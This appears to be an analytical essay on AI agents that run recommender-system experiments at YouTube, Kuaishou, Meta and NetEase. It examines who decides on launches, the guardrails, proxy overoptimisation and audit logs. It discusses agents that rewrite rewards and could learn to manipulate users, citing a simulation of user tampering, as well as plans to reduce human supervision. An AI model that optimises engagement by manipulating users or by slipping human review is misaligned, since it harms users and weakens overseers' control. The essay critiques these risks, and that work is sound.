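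The new reward in the table multiplies the old one by a factor of roughly this form:

$$f(x) = \max\left(a,\; 1-\frac{\max(0,x)}{k}\right)$$

Wang and colleagues say the factor reflects whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site, but they don't publish what $x$ is or the values of $a$ and $k$. Suppose $x$ is the number of minutes in which a viewer does nothing, $k$ is 20 and $a$ is 0.2. A viewing with eight idle minutes then gets 60% of its old reward, and one with 16 or more gets 20%. The ranker would learn to show fewer videos that people leave running. That would help someone who keeps falling asleep in front of autoplay, but it could also favour videos that demand constant attention over music that someone enjoys while cooking, and a gain of 0.05% is compatible with both effects.

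The online agent retuned the reward by adjusting four numbers in it, using only live results and no offline score. Within two weeks it found a setting that raised both metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months of trying.

A reinforcement learner can search for strategies tailored to individual users, which A/B tests alone are too coarse to find, and an outer loop that rewrites the reward can determine when those strategies are rewarded. Whether this happens at YouTube is unknown. The proxy reward is based on behaviour within sessions, and the 2024 ranker had only about 10,000 parameters, which limits how elaborate its strategies can be. But the user tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation also happened within a single visit.

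Of the two agents, only the online one has guardrails in its instructions, such as a rule that a certain metric may not rise by more than 1%. The offline agent writes the rewards, and its instructions list the metrics to improve and call for a balance of "exploration, exploitation, and innovation". The guardrails therefore apply only when the online agent picks candidates for live traffic.

### Who decides at other companies

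Other companies have divided the decisions differently. Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecHarness*, describe a system for advertising at Kuaishou in which experts list the permitted kinds of change, such as a new loss function or a different way of reading a user's history. A statistical rule called Thompson sampling then decides which kind to try next. For each kind of change $a$, the program draws a plausible success rate from its record so far,

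$$\tilde\theta_a \sim \text{Beta}(1+\text{successes}_a,\; 1+\text{failures}_a),$$

and tries the kinds with the highest draws. A kind with few trials has a wide range of plausible rates, so it still gets a chance. The language model only writes the code.

| System | What agents do | What people decide | Guardrails | Live results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentX* | Propose, write code, test, recommend | Which ideas to build, and exceptions to guardrails | Set by business area; moderate breaches go to people | 10 launchable changes in three weeks; time in app +0.56% |
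| *A/B Agent* | Propose strategies and retune them after each test | Whether a strategy endangers the system | Watch time, livestream sales, platform sales and orders | Five strategies tested; sales value +4.8% for the last |
| AutoLR, by Zhang and colleagues | Propose, write code, train, score offline | Which candidates to test live, and which to launch | Strict limits on protected offline measures | Nine launch reviews with gains |
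| RecHarness, by Ling and colleagues | Write code within a chosen direction | Objective, metric and permitted kinds of change | Limits on which code the agent may edit | One change tested for a week; revenue +0.53% |

NetEase's AutoLR leaves people the most control, since engineers choose which candidates to test live and people decide on every launch in a meeting. Meta's engineers also keep control of the objective, the final review and the live test.

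At Kuaishou, people review ideas before an agent writes any code. Of 374 ideas in the *AgentX* trial, 106 passed review and other checks, 100 reached a live test and 10 qualified for launch. The reasons for rejection suggest that this stage mostly prevents conflicts between experiments. In 65% of rejections, the setting the agent wanted to change was unavailable, usually because another experiment was using it. Only 1.2%, or about three ideas, were rejected for a weak hypothesis, a risk to a guardrail or a likely null result. The true number of weak ideas may be higher, because the team recorded only one reason per rejection and gave conflicts priority.

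People have the least say in *A/B Agent*, which handles shopping recommendations in short videos. Experts step in only to stop risks to the system, and the agent judges the benefits. The agent tried five strategies in eight days, on 10% of traffic. The last raised the value of sales by 4.8%, compared with 2.7% for a strategy that experts had tuned for 14 days. The confidence intervals, 2.4% to 7.3% and −0.2% to 5.6%, overlap a good deal. Orders rose by only 1.1%, so if the sales and order figures cover the same purchases, most of the gain came from people spending about 3.7% more per order. Each round lasted one or two days, which is too short to learn whether buyers regretted their purchases.

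Someone also has to decide what to do when a guardrail metric gets worse. In the Meta project, the agents' best model made search suggestions appear more slowly, which worsened a guardrail metric, and the company accepted this in return for more engagement. Li and colleagues note that an agent that optimizes only model quality would not have flagged the trade-off on its own.

Some developers want to reduce human involvement further. *CORAL* (2026) describes an agent that allocates computing resources within recommenders on two large social platforms. The agent raised engagement in A/B tests. People still supervise it, and the stated next step is to strengthen the automated guardrails so that it needs less supervision. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a more cautious approach that limits agents to certain decision points in the workflow.

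### More candidates, and a memory

The most obvious change is that more ideas get tested. An *AgentX* worker (one running copy of the system) kept about 12 experiments going at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer. Its ideas were less likely to lead to a launch (2.7%, compared with 5.1% for engineers' ideas), but it tried so many that it produced 3.7 times as much additional app time per week as an engineer.

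When a proxy ranks more candidates, it also overstates the winner by more. If offline scores follow a bell curve and half of their variance is error, then on average half of the winner's lead over the mean is error too, as with a flawed surrogate index. The best of 5 candidates scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 scores 2.51. Ranking 100 candidates instead of 5 therefore roughly doubles both the true gain and the amount by which the proxy overstates it. A short live test then removes only the errors that show up within a week or two.

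It is less clear how inventive the agents are. In *MLE Agents*, Li and colleagues report that their agents kept 325 of 1,097 candidate changes, and that several of those kept were designs the team had never tried. But *AutoRSE* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents 12 hours to improve a strong recommender, finds mostly engineering refinements and few higher-level ideas. YouTube's agent also drifted into trivial changes, such as trying a learning rate of 0.11 after 0.1, until engineers told it to be more adventurous. An agent that only adjusts learning rates is unlikely to invent a new way of manipulating people. The risk is greater when an agent can change the reward, because editing a few lines of it changes everything the ranker learns.

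An agent's memory of past experiments may matter more than how many it runs. A launch decision carries at most one bit of information, but YouTube's journal also records the size of each effect on several metrics, and the agent can read roughly 100 past trials at once. In a comparison of agents on improving the optimizer, those without any history did worst. An agent with a journal can see which kinds of change raised return visits and propose more of them, so its proposals are no longer blind variation. This is closer to reinforcement learning, although the agent still learns from whole versions of the system and can't tell which recommendation brought someone back.

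Memory also lets agents reuse designs from one part of a product in another. In two of the three shopping areas in *A/B Agent*, about half of the agent's proposals drew on strategies from elsewhere in the app. If a design raises sales by exploiting impulse purchases, the agent can try it in the other areas within days. Warnings can spread the same way. *AgentX* records why experiments failed, so if an extra boost for occasional users once damaged retention, the system treats similar ideas as risky in later rounds. These warnings can only cover harms that some metric recorded.

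### Do people still know why a version won?

An engineer who designs a change has at least a guess about why it should work, and can notice when the results don't fit. At YouTube, engineers now spend roughly no time on individual experiments and judge the outcome from the metrics. The agent explains why a change might help, but it does so before the test, so the explanation is still a guess even if the change works.

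Agents could plausibly still make selection easier to audit. People running ordinary tests often don't record why they expect a version to win, but an agent can do so every time. At Meta, the log holds the hypothesis, the exact code, the training job and the scores for every candidate, and engineers can rebuild the final model step by step from the starting point. An auditor could search such a log for every accepted change meant to make people return more often. It would be very hard to compile the same list by asking a few hundred engineers what they remember.

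Kuaishou goes further in its offline research on models. Before training, the agent has to state how a change is supposed to work and what the training logs should show if it does. In one case, a new gate component slightly improved accuracy, but the logs showed that the gate had stayed almost shut throughout. The system did not count the gain because the stated mechanism could not have produced it. The agent then changed one line so that the gate worked, and the improvement was about seven times as large. Human proposals rarely have to meet this standard in launch meetings. However, the rule only covers what happens inside the model, not why people respond to it.

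A live experiment in *AgentX* shows how far a written explanation can help. The agent proposed to favour videos that people share, save or replay, with the formula

$$S_1 = B\,(1+\beta P),$$

where $B$ is the existing score and $P$ measures those later actions. Watch time barely rose, and several measures of the variety of people's interests fell slightly. The evaluation agent's diagnosis was that the formula probably also promoted bait, since low-quality viral videos get shared too. The next version was

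$$S_2 = B_d\,(1+\beta(u)\max(P-\tau,0)),$$

where $B_d$ is a score aimed at watch time and $\beta(u)$ depends on how active the user is. Watch time rose by 0.071%.

The team describes the threshold $\tau$ as a quality gate, but the formula removes the bonus from videos with a low $P$ and keeps it for those with the highest. Bait that gets many shares therefore passes, unless $P$ already excludes it in some way. The published account reports stable user-experience guardrails for the second test but no new figures on variety. So the explanation may well be wrong, and nobody could have discovered that from watch time alone. A reader can see the problem because the agent wrote down both the reason and the formula, which can be compared.

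Incomplete logs make experiments run by agents harder to audit. When Zhang and colleagues audited AutoLR's archive, they found that it recorded the acceptance threshold for only 480 of 1,586 evaluations. It held no structured guardrail data for one of the two feeds. It also lacked a complete link between the candidates that agents had scored offline and the packages that users received, so people cannot trace some launched changes back to the reasoning behind them.

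A company could extend Kuaishou's rule from models to users. If an agent predicts that a change will increase return visits because people will find better videos, it would also have to predict, before the test, that satisfaction in surveys will rise and that fewer people will hide or report what they see. If visits rise but the other predictions don't hold, the company would treat the gain as unexplained and delay the launch. This would take little extra work once the agents already write hypotheses and read results, but someone would have to collect the survey answers.

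### What the companies measured in users

None of these papers reports a measured effect on users' well-being, regret or ability to stop. Almost all of the live results concern engagement, sales, revenue or similar quantities. *AgentX* goes slightly beyond the usual totals with diagnostics on the variety of interests and on watch time by age group, but these also come from what people did in the app.

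YouTube is the hardest case to judge. Wang and colleagues say they aim for long-term user satisfaction, and a reward can draw on roughly 100 signals and combinations, including survey answers. But they don't name the metrics behind their results, so a gain of 0.05% could reflect mostly higher satisfaction or mostly more time spent.

Meta's result has a similar problem. Its agents improved the suggestions that appear when someone taps the search bar, before typing anything, and search volume rose by 0.23%. People may have found useful things to search for, or the suggestions may have distracted them from what they came to do. Bing's faulty search results also raised the number of queries. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not discussed in much detail risks such as a badly specified reward or uneven effects across users. Ling and colleagues write that production experiments need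 "appropriate review and safeguards for affected users", but they don't mention any in describing their own test on 10% of traffic.

The live tests were also too short to show slow effects on retention. Those with a published length ran from one day to just over a week. Kuaishou could have run a cumulative holdout for its agents' ten launchable changes and surveyed users inside and outside it months later. None of the companies has published such a comparison for changes that agents made.
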